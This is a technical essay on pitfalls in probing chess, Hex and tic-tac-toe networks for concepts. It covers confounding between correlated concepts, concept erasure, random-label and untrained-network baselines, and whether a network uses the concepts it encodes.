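Nobody seems to have published a table of correlations between Stockfish's terms. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) computes ten of the terms for the same positions, which is the data such a table needs, but reports each term separately. It studies a program that overrides a simulated human player's move in about 5 percent of positions. For players rated 800, the share of positions with a high king-safety score differed by 18.6 percentage points between positions with and without an override. The difference was 8.5 points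 for mobility and 7.3 for threats. These could be three separate findings or one, because a player attacking an exposed king usually also has active pieces and threats.

The closest published figure is from Slater, who found a correlation of 0.83 between mobility and control of space in master games and concluded that the two concepts are "nearly identical". The figure may not apply to Stockfish's terms, because Slater defines space differently. He counts squares in the opponent's half that the opponent can't use for at least one move, while Stockfish counts safe squares on a player's own side of the board. Hartmann analysed 60,177 positions from grandmaster games and found that different ways of counting mobility also correlate highly with one another. A probe that predicts the number of attacked squares may therefore have found the number of legal moves instead.

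### Scoring 0.64 on a concept that isn't there

Let *A* be material and *B* king safety, both scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8. We can then write

*B* = 0.8*A* + *e*,

where *e* is the part of king safety that is uncorrelated with material. Since *B* has a variance of 1 and 0.8*A* has a variance of 0.64, *e* has a variance of 0.36.

Now suppose a layer encodes *A* and nothing else. The best linear prediction of *B* is 0.8*A*, which leaves an average squared error of 0.36. So

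r² = 1 − 0.36/1 = 0.64.

The probe explains almost two thirds of the variance in king safety (*B*), although the layer encodes only material (*A*). If we train it to predict *B* − 0.8*A* instead, r² drops to 0, because that label is *e*, the part of king safety that is uncorrelated with everything in the layer.

Several weaker correlations can together cause the same problem. If a layer encodes three mutually uncorrelated concepts that each have a correlation of only 0.5 with king safety, a probe that combines them gets an r² of 3 × 0.25 = 0.75.

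### Using the wrong feature when the right one is available

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use correlated features even when the network represents the concept itself and the concept's own features would give perfect accuracy.

Their proof considers a case that is easy for the probe. The network is fixed, it stores the concept and the other features in separate activations, and the concept's activations alone are enough to classify every training example correctly. The proof also assumes that the activations are centred on zero and that the probe maximises its margin, meaning that it makes its least confident correct answer as confident as possible for weights of a given size. Finally, it assumes that the other features also predict the label correctly for the examples closest to the boundary of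 a probe that uses only the concept.

A small example shows why the probe then uses both. Suppose one activation measures how exposed the opponent's king is, another measures the material lead, and the label is whether the king is in danger:

| Position | Exposure | Material | In danger? | Score from exposure alone | Score from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1.41 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | No | −1 | −1.41 |
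| 3 | 3 | −1 | Yes | 3 | 1.41 |
| 4 | −3 | 1 | No | −3 | −1.41 |

A positive score means "yes". A probe with a weight of 1 on exposure and 0 on material classifies all four positions correctly, but positions 1 and 2 are only 1 away from the boundary. With weights of 0.71 on each, which keep the weight vector the same length (0.71² + 0.71² ≈ 1), every position is 1.41 away. A margin-maximising probe therefore weights material as heavily as exposure, even though material agrees with the label in only half of the positions. This probe wrongly classifies a new position with an exposure of 1 and a material score of −2 as "no".

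Unpenalised logistic regression approaches the same solution when the classes are perfectly separable, but the proof doesn't apply to the penalised least-squares probes from the AlphaZero study.

The sparsity penalty in those probes can also shift weight to the wrong feature. Suppose king safety is spread over 10,000 uncorrelated activations, as in the earlier example, while a single activation encodes material. The correlation between king safety and material is again 0.8. With λ = 0.01, the probe gives all of its weight to material, for an r² of 0.64. With λ = 0.003, it uses both and reaches an r² of 0.94. Tuning would select the lower λ, but the probe would still give material a weight of 0.33.

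### What this does to attempts to erase a concept

Some researchers try to remove a concept from a network by training a probe for it and deleting the direction the probe uses. In the four-position example, deleting the direction with equal weights changes the two activations to

exposure: (exposure − material)/2

material: (material − exposure)/2.

Suppose two positions both have a material score of 1, but king exposure is 3 in one and −3 in the other. The first step changes the material activation to −1 in the first position and 2 in the second. A network that used only material before would now evaluate them differently because of king exposure, the concept this step was supposed to remove. A second step deletes the one remaining direction, which destroys the information about both concepts.

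Kumar and colleagues tested this on text classifiers that they had trained not to use the concept, so removing it should have changed nothing. In one task, the classifier had to recognise contradictions between sentences, and the concept was whether negation words such as "never" were present. Repeated deletion reduced the classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation they tried except zero. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60 percent. Stopping early didn't solve the problem. On an artificial data set where the two labels agreed in 80 percent of examples, by the time the classifier's accuracy began to drop, it relied more on the unwanted concept than it had before any deletion.

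A drop in performance after such a deletion is therefore poor evidence that the network used the concept. Kumar and colleagues found similar failures when, instead of deleting a direction, they trained the network to make the probe fail. The probe's accuracy after removal is also hard to interpret. If king danger and a material lead agree in 80 percent of positions, a probe could still be right about king danger 80 percent of the time after a perfect removal, by predicting it from material.

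Pálsson and Björnsson avoided this kind of erasure by leaving positions with the concept out of the network's training data. They left out at most 14 percent of the data and checked that every stage of the game was still well represented. But positions that share one concept often share others. They acknowledge that they may also have removed valuable correlated concepts, and that this needs more investigation.

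### Keeping the other concept constant

The simplest remedy is to choose positions in which the confounder doesn't vary. If both players have the same pieces, a probe can't predict mobility from who is ahead in material. Kumar and colleagues use the same idea to train a "clean" probe on examples that all have the same value of the confounding label.

Balancing the label alone doesn't stop a probe from relying on a correlated concept. McGrath and colleagues used equal numbers of positions with and without each yes/no concept, but didn't match the two groups on anything else. For example, if the concept is whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen, the opponent has a queen in every "yes" position. If the opponent has no queen in 40 percent of the "no" positions, a probe that detects only whether the queen is on the board is right in all of the "yes" positions and 40 percent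 of the others. Its accuracy is 0.70, or 0.40 when rescaled so that chance is 0. If the positions are still balanced but the opponent has a queen in all of them, the same probe's rescaled score falls to 0.

Matching on material leaves other confounders in place. Slater examined 380 master games in which neither player had won material by move 20 and still found a close relation between the lead in mobility at that point and the result. A probe that detects who is winning could therefore still predict mobility. Matching on more properties soon leaves few positions in each group. Five properties with four levels each give 1,024 combinations, so 160,000 positions would average only about 156 per combination, and many combinations would have far fewer.

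A concept vector represents a concept as a direction in a network's activations. One type records how much each activation varies with the concept's label. If material and king safety occupy separate activations and have a correlation of 0.8, this vector for king safety has components of 0.8 and 1, so it points 39 degrees away from the king-safety activation. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns of such mixed directions and recommends usually taking all training examples from one class of the network's main task. In chess, this could mean using only positions that the network considers about equal. The study adds that the examples with and without the concept must both be representative of that class. Positions where a player has enough of an attack to compensate for being a rook down may not be representative of equal positions.

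### Removing what the other concept predicts

Matching discards many positions, whereas subtracting 0.8*A* from the label keeps them all. For example, researchers could fit mobility to piece counts on the training positions, subtract the prediction and train the probe on what remains. But a low score on this residual doesn't show that the concept is missing:

| What the layer encodes | r² on *B* | r² on *B* − 0.8*A* | r² on *B* when the probe also gets *A* |
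|---|---|---|---|
| *A* only | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| *B* only | 1.00 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| *A* and *B* | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If a layer encodes king safety perfectly but doesn't encode material, a probe on that layer scores only 0.36 on the residual, because it would need material to subtract the part of king safety that material predicts.

Conditional probing, in the last column, avoids this problem by giving the probe the value of *A* along with the activations. Material alone predicts king safety with an r² of 0.64, so only an r² above 0.64 is evidence that the layer adds information. *ICON decomposition* (2026) likewise proposes auditing several concepts together, because treating a single probe's accuracy as importance produces false positives for merely correlated concepts.

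Both methods can fail if the relation between the concepts is curved. Stockfish's king-safety penalty grows with the square of the king danger, for example. Suppose *A* follows a bell curve and

*B* = 0.8*A* + 0.6(*A*² − 1)/√2.

The correlation is still 0.8, but now *B* depends only on *A*. Subtracting 0.8*A* leaves the squared part, so a probe on a layer that encodes both *A* and *A*² gets an r² of 1 on the residual. To avoid this, researchers would have to subtract the best curved prediction, or give the conditional probe *A*² as well as *A*.

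An imperfect measure of the confounder causes a similar failure. Suppose a layer encodes only the network's own valuation of material, which has a 0.8 correlation with king safety. Suppose also that Stockfish's material score is a noisy version of that valuation and has a 0.95 correlation with it. Stockfish's score alone then predicts king safety with an r² of 0.95² × 0.8² = 0.58. Adding the activations raises this to 0.64, although the layer encodes nothing about the king.

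Controlling for correlated concepts can also remove too much. Once the probe gets all the terms that make up Stockfish's total, almost nothing is left to predict, however well the network encodes the total. When the concepts in the probe correlate closely, its individual weights become unstable. The same problem affects attempts to predict a network's value from Stockfish's terms.

### Changing one thing at a time

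A minimal pair is two positions that differ in the concept and as little else as possible. For example, castling rights affect Stockfish's king-safety score, according to *Giraffe* (2015), a paper on a chess engine that learns its own evaluation. Two positions can have the same pieces on the same squares and differ only in whether White may still castle. Material and the squares the pieces attack are then the same, so neither can explain a difference in the probe's prediction.

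But these pairs test only one part of king safety. Kumar and colleagues suggest such pairs as an alternative to erasing concepts with probes, but note that the result depends on how diverse the examples are and whether they cover every aspect of the concept. Testing for attackers requires moving a piece towards the king, which usually changes mobility and often threats too.

The rules of chess make some concepts even harder to separate. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen in an absolute pin, which can't move without exposing its own king to check. Suppose White has a king on e1 and a queen on e4, and Black has a rook on e8, with no other pieces between them. The rook can capture the queen. To create a partner position in which it can't, a researcher might move the queen to d3 or remove it, but either change puts White's king in check.

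Adding a black pawn on e6 instead would block the rook without leaving White in check, but it would also change material, pawn structure and the rook's mobility. In this kind of position, every edit that changes whether the queen can be captured also changes some other concept. Researchers can only choose which other concepts change, and check that the probe's output doesn't depend on that choice.

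### Reversing the usual correlation

If king safety (*B*) normally goes along with a material lead (*A*), researchers can test the probe on positions where the player with more material has the less safe king. If the correlation in these positions is −0.8, a probe that outputs 0.8*A* has an average squared error of 1.6² + 0.36 = 2.92, so its r² falls from 0.64 to −1.92. A probe that measures *B* directly still has an r² of 1.

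Kumar and colleagues turn this comparison into a score for yes/no labels. They take the examples that go against the usual correlation and compare the probe's accuracy on them with that of a clean probe:

spuriousness = |1 − probe's accuracy / clean probe's accuracy|.

If the probe is right in 40 percent of these positions and the clean probe is right in 80 percent, the score is |1 − 0.4/0.8| = 0.5.

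When a player has given up a pawn for quick development, the side with less material has more mobility, which reverses their usual relation. A mobility probe that relies on material would therefore fail on these positions. The same player will often have an attack on the king as well, so a probe that relies on king danger could do well. A failure also doesn't show that the layer doesn't represent mobility, since a margin-maximising probe may mix in material even when mobility has its own activation available.

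### What held-out positions can rule out

A high score on held-out positions makes it unlikely that the probe merely memorised its training examples. McGrath and colleagues point out that such a score also shows that any confounder carries over to new positions. The score can't rule out a confounder, because training and test positions from the same games have the same correlations. The probe that uses only material gets an r² of 0.64 on both sets. More test positions would only make that estimate more precise.

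*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists two main challenges for probing, which are that it needs carefully chosen data and that it detects correlations instead of causal variables. *Probing the Probes* (2025) warns that users may be overconfident that a probe has captured its target concept, and visualises what concept vectors respond to in order to interpret them. In chess, researchers could look at the positions a king-safety probe scores highest. If most of them are endgames with few attackers left, the probe may have learned the stage of the game.

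## Which baselines show that training put the concept there?

A probe can score well even on a network with random weights, because the pieces on the board determine every Stockfish term and the network passes some of that information on. To show that training produced a concept, researchers have to compare the probe's score on the trained network with its scores on baselines that training can't have affected.

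### Probing the input

The simplest baseline is a probe trained on the network's input, which McGrath and colleagues included for every concept. If this probe predicts a concept as well as a probe trained on layer 10, the layer 10 score is no evidence that the network computes the concept, because a weighted sum of the piece locations is enough to predict it. One side's piece count, for example, is such a sum.

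If a probe on a layer does better than a probe on the input, the gain is harder to interpret. AlphaZero's input has 8 × 8 × 119 = 7,616 numbers, while each layer has 16,384, so a probe on a layer has more than twice as many numbers to combine. McGrath and colleagues note that even an untrained network increases the dimensionality this way. The gain may therefore come from having more varied numbers to choose from rather than anything the network learned.

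### Probing an untrained network

Random weights can make a concept linearly decodable when it wasn't before. Take the question of whether White has a king on g1 with a pawn in front of it on g2. Let *k* be 1 if the king is on g1 and *p* be 1 if a white pawn is on g2. The answer is *k* × *p*, which no weighted sum of *k* and *p* can reproduce. Now suppose that one activation in an untrained layer happens to be

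*u* = 0.9*k* + 0.5*p* − 0.7, with negative results replaced by 0.

| *k* | *p* | *u* | (*u* − 0.2*k*)/0.5 | *k* × *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |

If the layer also passes *k* on, a linear probe can now get the answer exactly right. Many weights other than 0.9, 0.5 and −0.7 would also work. With thousands of random combinations to choose from, a probe will often find some that help.

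A probe on an untrained network of the same design measures how much of a score comes from this kind of mixing. The step 0 checkpoint of a training run can serve as the untrained network. Later checkpoints have already learned something, so comparing against one understates what training added.

Probes could barely read Stockfish's total score from AlphaZero early in training, so the comparison suggests that training put that concept there. But probes could already detect material advantage and mate threats in Hammersborg and Strümke's 6×6 network before training, so a high score for those two concepts afterwards would have been weak evidence of learning.

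A sparsity penalty can make the untrained-network baseline unfairly weak. If the untrained network's activations are half as large as the trained network's, the probe needs weights twice as large to make the same predictions, which doubles the penalty. Researchers can avoid this by rescaling every activation to a variance of 1 before fitting the probe. They should also use several untrained networks, because the probe's accuracy on a single one might be unusually high or low by chance.

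### Fresh random numbers as labels

McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on a random concept, which gives each position a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They write that this control ensures the probes learn about specific concepts "rather than simply separability of arbitrary points".

The held-out score can't show that, because no probe can predict these numbers, however powerful it is. The number for a test position has nothing to do with the board, the activations or the numbers in the training set. If the probe's predictions have a mean of 0 and a variance of *v*, the average squared error is 1 + *v*, so

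r² = 1 − (1 + *v*)/1 = −*v*.

When the labels are random numbers, the best possible score on new positions is an r² of 0, which a probe gets by always predicting the mean. In the textbook case, an unpenalised probe with 16,384 weights and 100,000 training positions gets an r² of about 0.16 on the training positions and −0.20 on new ones. A sparsity penalty brings the score on new positions close to 0. A probe powerful enough to compute king safety from the piece locations would also score about 0 on random numbers, so this control can't show whether a probe reads king safety from the network or computes it itself.

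Random labels can reveal leakage. If the score is clearly above 0, the code may be testing on training positions by mistake, or the same positions may be in both the training and test sets. This check can detect duplicates only if the program gives a position the same random number every time it appears. Otherwise, duplicates don't raise the score.

### Random labels that a probe can memorise

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, constructed random labels that a probe can learn. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they drew a random tag once for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred. If "love" drew the tag for adjectives, it counted as an adjective in every sentence. A probe can get this right in new sentences by identifying the word from the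 activations and remembering its tag. They then define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with a narrower hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The small neural network labels parts of speech with 97.3 percent accuracy and the linear probe with 97.2 percent, but the network is 21.6 points better at memorising arbitrary tags. Its part-of-speech score is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, didn't reliably make them more selective.

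Selectivity can also change the verdict on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's two layers with a version that kept ELMo's trained representations of individual words but combined them across the sentence with random weights:

| Activations (linear probe) | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
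| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

On accuracy alone, training seems to have added almost nothing to the second layer. But words are harder to identify from that layer, so the probe there can't rely as much on memorizing that "the" is an article. Hewitt and Liang conclude that it must rely on something ELMo learned. They also cite Zhang and Bowman, who found that trained networks clearly outperform untrained ones when the probe has fewer examples. Matching an untrained network's accuracy is therefore a reason to doubt that training put the concept there, and repeating the comparison with a tenth of the probe's training positions is an easy way to check.

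Other researchers have criticised the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that predicting fixed random tags is a rather trivial task unlike language, since the best model for it just memorises the tags. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works through prompts scored 74.48 percent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on parts of speech. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a probe's success on random labels comes from the probe alone. If the activations make each word easy to identify, they help the probe learn any fixed labelling of words.

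*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to communicate the labels to someone who has the activations. Labels that are hard for a probe to learn take more bits, so they count as harder to extract even if the probe eventually predicts them correctly. The paper argues that, unlike selectivity, this measure doesn't require careful tuning of the probe.

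Control tasks remain a standard recommendation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a control task as assigning random labels to inputs. If each chess position occurs only once, applying that definition literally would give every position a fresh random label. Control accuracy would then always be about chance, and selectivity would just be accuracy minus chance.

### What recurs in chess?

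Chess positions rarely recur after the opening, so researchers need to assign random labels by some recurring property, as control tasks in language do by word. For example, they could draw one random label for each combination of piece counts.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a language model's step-by-step reasoning. Its probes predict whether inserting the activations from one step into another run will succeed. Early steps succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only how far along a step is. One control assigns a single random label to all activations from the same place in the reasoning. Another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same place. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average area under the ROC curve of 0.284 in one model and 0.263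 in another.

Shuffling within groups would suit engine labels well: researchers could group positions by piece counts and shuffle the king-safety labels inside each group. The shuffled labels would still be related to material but to nothing else on the board. If a probe scores no higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, there is no evidence that it has found anything except material.

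### Shuffled boards

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* scrambles the board instead of the labels. In Hex, players try to connect opposite edges of a board of hexagonal cells. The researchers moved each cell to a random new location, using the same rearrangement for every board. They ran the scrambled boards through the network and trained a probe to predict whether the original board had contained a given pattern, such as a bridge (two pieces that can connect in either of two ways). The scrambling is reversible, so it loses no information, but it scatters cells that used to touch.

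The researchers call the difference in accuracy between real and scrambled boards "selectivity", after Hewitt and Liang. This measure keeps the real labels and changes only the input, so it differs from Hewitt and Liang's. A selectivity of 0.2 in Hex therefore can't be compared with one of 0.2 for parts of speech.

A linear probe on the raw input gets the same score on real and scrambled boards, since it can move its weights along with the cells. Any gap between the two scores in a later layer must therefore come from what the network does with the board. In Hex, two patterns related to ladders, a tactic in the game, had low selectivity because the probes detected them easily. The researchers suggest that these patterns have fewer possible configurations because they lie along the edges.

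The scrambled-board control may be too easy to beat for a network trained only on real boards. The Hex network had no built-in knowledge of which cells touch, but it learned this during training. By the fifteenth of twenty checkpoints, the cells with the most similar first-layer weights were nearly always neighbours on the board. That alone could make many local patterns easier for a probe to read on real boards than on scrambled ones, even if the network had learned nothing specific to bridges. A gap between real and scrambled boards is therefore good evidence that the network is sensitive to board geometry, but weaker evidence that it has a particular concept.

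In chess, the gap could appear without any training. AlphaZero's convolutions combine neighbouring squares from the start, so scrambling can hurt an untrained network as well. Here are some invented accuracies:

| Network | Real boards | Scrambled boards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Trained | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Training accounts for only 0.08 of the 0.20. Scrambling all 64 squares would also put pawns on the first rank and kings next to each other, which never happens in the network's training data. A milder scramble would reorder only the files, using the same order for every position. Pawns would stay on their ranks and rooks would keep their open files, but diagonals and the pawn shelter around the king would be disrupted.

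### The same model before and after reinforcement learning

Many networks don't start from random weights, so they need a different baseline. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach tic-tac-toe to small language models already trained on text. The best of these models chose an optimal move in 8.0 percent of positions before reinforcement learning, and in 71.6 percent after a run that trained it directly on finding the best move.

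They probed each model before and after this training. One label was the strategic situation, e.g. whether the player to move has a guaranteed win or must block a threat, which a program determined by solving the game. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve for a linear probe on the middle layer of the best model:

| Property | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.000 | 1.000 |
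| Stage of the game | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Row, column and diagonal patterns | 0.861 | 0.856 |
| Strategic situation | 0.686 | 0.684 |

The model could already track the game perfectly and had some grasp of strategy before it trained on a single game of tic-tac-toe, so the "after" column alone doesn't show that reinforcement learning taught it either. The strategy score changed by only 0.002 with training, far less than the variation between test folds, which was about 0.011. The other two models showed no upward trend, and a nonlinear probe on the best model fell from 0.75 to 0.73. Still, the strategy score isn't due to chance. Nagar and Tan shuffled the labels 999 times for a similar linear probe that scored 0.651 after training, and the highest score on shuffled labels was 0.56.

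Shuffled labels couldn't have revealed this. Nagar and Tan write that shuffling also addresses the probe's capacity, but on held-out positions it has the same weakness as fresh random numbers, because even a probe that could solve tic-tac-toe by itself would score around 0.5. Shuffling shows how high a probe can score by chance when test positions are limited. A network with random weights wouldn't have been enough either, because a gain over it could have come from the earlier training on text. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers need to probe the model as it was just before that stage.

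Nagar and Tan conclude that reinforcement learning "neither adds nor removes concept information". Their measurements support a narrower claim, as their own list of limitations suggests. They tested seven properties in eleven of the model's 28 layers, and they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes out any reasoning, so the scores would not reflect strategic information it works out while writing. A perfect score also cannot improve, so it can hide changes. In the middle layer, the activations vary most along one direction, and the share of that variation explained by whose turn it is fell from 0.151 to 0.062, while the probe's score stayed at 1.000.

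### One accuracy, several baselines

Suppose a probe on a trained chess network detects whether the player to move has a pawn directly in front of the king. Half the positions have the property, and the probe is right in 80 percent of 30,000 test positions. The baseline accuracies are invented:

| Baseline | Accuracy | Gain of the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random labels | 0.50 | 0.30 |
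| Input | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Untrained network | 0.79 | 0.01 |

The probe on the trained network scores 0.80, which is half as many errors as the probe on the input makes, but only 0.01 better than the probe on the untrained network. Convolutions combine information from the king's square and the square in front of it whatever their weights are, so the network's design accounts for nearly the whole gain over the input. With this many test positions, the standard error of each accuracy is only about 0.002, so the 0.01 difference is probably real, but it's too small to support a claim that training taught the network about pawn shelter. If the probe on the untrained network had scored 0.61, the same 0.80 would have been good evidence for that claim.

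### Which baselines should a study with engine labels use?

The most important baselines are probes trained on the input and on several untrained networks, using the same positions and labels and tuning the penalty separately for each. The layer-by-layer gain over the untrained networks is the best estimate of what training made readable. If the network began as a copy of another trained model, researchers should probe that model too.

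Fresh random labels are worth running once to test the code. A control task with recurring labels matters most for probes more powerful than a weighted sum, because they can memorise more. Scrambled boards are optional, and need an untrained network for comparison if the architecture has the board's geometry built in.

None of these baselines deals with the possibility that training taught the network about material, which the probe then used to predict king safety. For that, researchers can shuffle the king-safety labels among positions with the same piece counts, and do so for the trained and the untrained network. With invented r² values:

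| Network | Real labels | Labels shuffled within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Trained | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Gain | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Training raised the score by 0.40 on the real labels and by 0.25 on the shuffled labels, where only material can help. The difference of 0.15 is what training added beyond material, although it could still come from another concept, such as mobility, that correlates with king safety when the piece counts are the same.

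## Can a network encode a concept and not use it?

A network could encode a concept that a linear probe reads easily, yet not use it to choose moves. Detecting this requires a game in which a move clearly shows whether the player used the concept. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* uses Hex, and compares what probes could read from an AlphaZero-type network with how the network played in positions built around the same concepts.

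### Bridges and dead cells

Hex players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Black tries to join two opposite sides with an unbroken chain of stones, and White tries to join the other two. Stones never move or leave the board. One player always succeeds, so there are no draws.

A bridge joins two stones that don't touch. Seymour's strategy guide *Hex* gives an example with white stones on c6 and e5. The empty cells d5 and d6 each touch both stones. If Black fills one, White fills the other, so Black can't separate the stones. *The Game of Hex* adds that a player can leave a bridge unfinished and play elsewhere.

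*Captured-Reversible Moves and Star Decomposition Domination in Hex* (Henderson and Hayward, 2013) defines an empty cell as live if there is some way to fill the rest of the board so that the cell's colour decides the winner. All other empty cells are dead, so they can't affect the result, whoever fills them. For example, the empty cell d5 is dead if Black has stones on four of its six neighbours, c5, c6, d6 and e5. The other two neighbours, d4 and e4, touch each other. A white chain through d5 would have to enter from one of them and leave by the other, so it could skip d5. Black doesn't need d5 either, because the four black stones already form a chain, and a black stone on d4 or e4 would touch that chain.

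One player effectively owns each group of captured cells. In Seymour's example, a black stone on c2, one row from Black's edge, captures c1 and d1. If White fills one of them, Black fills the other, and White's new stone is then dead.

These concepts are easier to test than Stockfish's terms because their consequences follow from the rules. A bridge guarantees a connection, while a high mobility score only tends to go with good results. However, according to Henderson and Hayward, nobody knows how hard it is in general to decide whether a Hex cell is dead. Programs therefore look for patterns known to contain dead cells, so the labels can miss dead cells that don't match any of these patterns.

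### Separate boards for probing and for play

The Hex researchers tested nine concepts. Seven are positive concepts, which help their owner connect: the bridge, three larger patterns inside the board, connections to the edge and two ladder patterns. The other two, dead cells and captured cells, are negative concepts, meaning that a player should not move there. The network came from an agent that another researcher had trained on a 9×9 board, with 21 copies saved during training.

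For the probes, the researchers generated 2,500 boards per concept. They placed the pattern somewhere on an empty board and added random enemy stones. On boards without the concept, they scattered the pattern's stones at random, so a probe couldn't succeed by counting stones. For comparison, they also measured each probe's accuracy on boards with shuffled cells.

They built another 100 boards per concept to test how the agent plays. In a bridge test, the bridge is the only gap in Black's chain between its two edges, and White has a nearly complete chain that runs through the bridge. White fills one of the bridge's two cells. Black wins by filling the other and otherwise loses. The tests for dead and captured cells have no winning move to find, so the agent plays both sides from a board that contains such a cell, and it passes the test if it never fills the cell.

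The researchers acknowledge that a player who has never noticed bridges but sees that White is about to win will also choose the right cell in the bridge test. The same weakness affects the tests for the other positive concepts. The agent's scores differed somewhat between concepts, which the researchers take as a sign that the particular pattern still mattered. An appendix to *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* covers tests without forced play, which the agent passed less often.

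### Search finds the concepts first

By the end of training, the agent could use all the positive concepts to win, and probes could detect them. Short-term concepts are patterns that win the game at once when used, while long-term concepts are patterns not yet connected to the edges. Probes detected short-term concepts best in the final layers and, by the end of training, long-term ones best in the middle layers. Networks with only two or four layers showed the same split. The researchers suggest that short-term concepts may require information from the whole board, and therefore more layers, or may feed directly into the choice of move. Only the second explanation would be evidence of use, and the study doesn't test which is right.

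The agent's play began to improve about halfway through training, before probe accuracy did. The full agent, with its tree search, started passing more tests before the policy head did on its own. The researchers conclude that the search finds a concept first and the network learns it later, as training adjusts the policy head to match the search.

A search can pass a bridge test without representing bridges, by trying Black's possible replies, following each to the end of the game and finding one that wins. The full agent's success is therefore weak evidence of what its network encodes at that point, and the policy head's moves are the fairer comparison.

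The policy head also shows that a network can use a concept partially. The researchers measured how often it scored the correct move more than one standard deviation above the average move, and this share rose earlier than the share of tests it passed. At that earlier stage, the network already gave the correct move a high score but gave another move a higher one, which a pass-or-fail test counts as not using the concept.

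The order of events is not certain. The researchers date the start of learning to the first checkpoint 5 percent above the baseline. With 100 boards, a pass rate of 20 percent has a standard error of 4 points, so a small early rise could be due to chance. Pass rates and probe accuracies are also measured on different scales, so a 5 percent gain may not mean the same amount of learning in each. Both levelled off at about the same time, near the end of training.

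### Does a wasted move show an unused concept?

At the end of training, the agent still made moves that couldn't affect the game in 25 percent of the tests for the negative concepts, dead and captured cells. Probes also detected these two concepts less well than the others, so the agent may have filled dead cells because its network barely encoded the concept, not because it encoded the concept and didn't use it.

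It may also have filled them because it had nothing to lose. Henderson and Hayward show that a move to a dead cell is equivalent to a pass. An extra stone never hurts its owner in Hex, so with perfect play afterwards there are only three cases:

| Situation of the player to move | Result of filling a dead cell |
|---|---|
| Loses whatever they play | Still loses |
| Would win even after a pass | Still wins |
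| Wins with the right move but would lose after a pass | Loses |

Filling a dead cell is a mistake only in the third case. The tests continue to the end of the game, but one player usually has a connection that the other can't break well before then. From that point, every move by either player leads to the same result. The agent's training rewards winning but not winning quickly, and 49 of 100 games in the study's appendix took more moves than necessary. The researchers suggest that the agent has no "qualms" about wasted moves that don't change the outcome.

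Some of the failures involving captured cells may be correct moves. Seymour points out that if the losing player refuses to resign, the winner may have to fill captured cells to complete the chain. In the earlier example, the black stone on c2 reaches Black's edge only when Black fills c1 or d1. An agent that plays both sides to the end will sometimes need such a move, but the test counts it as a failure.

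The 25 percent is also hard to interpret without a comparison. It counts games, so if a game lasts another 20 moves, an average chance of 1.4 percent per move is enough:

1 − 0.986²⁰ ≈ 0.25.

Random moves might do worse than the agent. If a game fills half of the remaining empty cells, random play fills a given dead cell half the time. By that standard the agent avoids dead cells to some extent, and its pass rate improved during training. But if a better player finishes the game with more of the board empty, it will leave more dead cells unfilled even if it doesn't recognise them, which could explain part of the improvement.

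The Hex study therefore doesn't establish that the network encodes the concept of dead cells without using it. The researchers also say they haven't shown that failing to recognise a concept on a given board causes the network to fail to use it there.

### What would a clean demonstration need?

A clean test would use only positions from the third row of the table, where filling the dead cell turns a win into a loss. Programs that play Hex perfectly on small boards could find these positions. The winning move shouldn't be so obvious that the network finds it without considering the dead cell. The network would have to play without search, because search could correct its mistakes.

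Researchers would then have to probe the same boards on which they test play. A probe with a high average accuracy may fail on exactly the boards where the network goes wrong. Here are invented results for two networks on 200 such boards:

| | Boards | Network A fills the dead cell | Network B fills the dead cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe detects the dead cell | 180 | 45 (25%) | 9 (5%) |
| Probe misses it | 20 | 5 (25%) | 16 (80%) |

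Network A makes mistakes at the same rate whether or not the probe can read the concept, as one would expect if the network encodes the concept without using it. Network B makes most of its mistakes where the concept is hard to read, which suggests that it uses the concept. This doesn't prove use, because crowded boards might be difficult for the probe and the network for separate reasons.

To settle that, researchers could change the activations so that the probe's output switches from "dead" to "live" and see whether the network becomes more likely to fill the cell. If its moves stayed the same, they would need to show that a similar change affects its moves when applied to a concept it does use, such as the bridge. Otherwise the change may have missed the activations that matter. The direction a probe uses can also mix several concepts, so a change in play wouldn't by itself show that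 the network uses the dead-cell concept.

### A property that can't help

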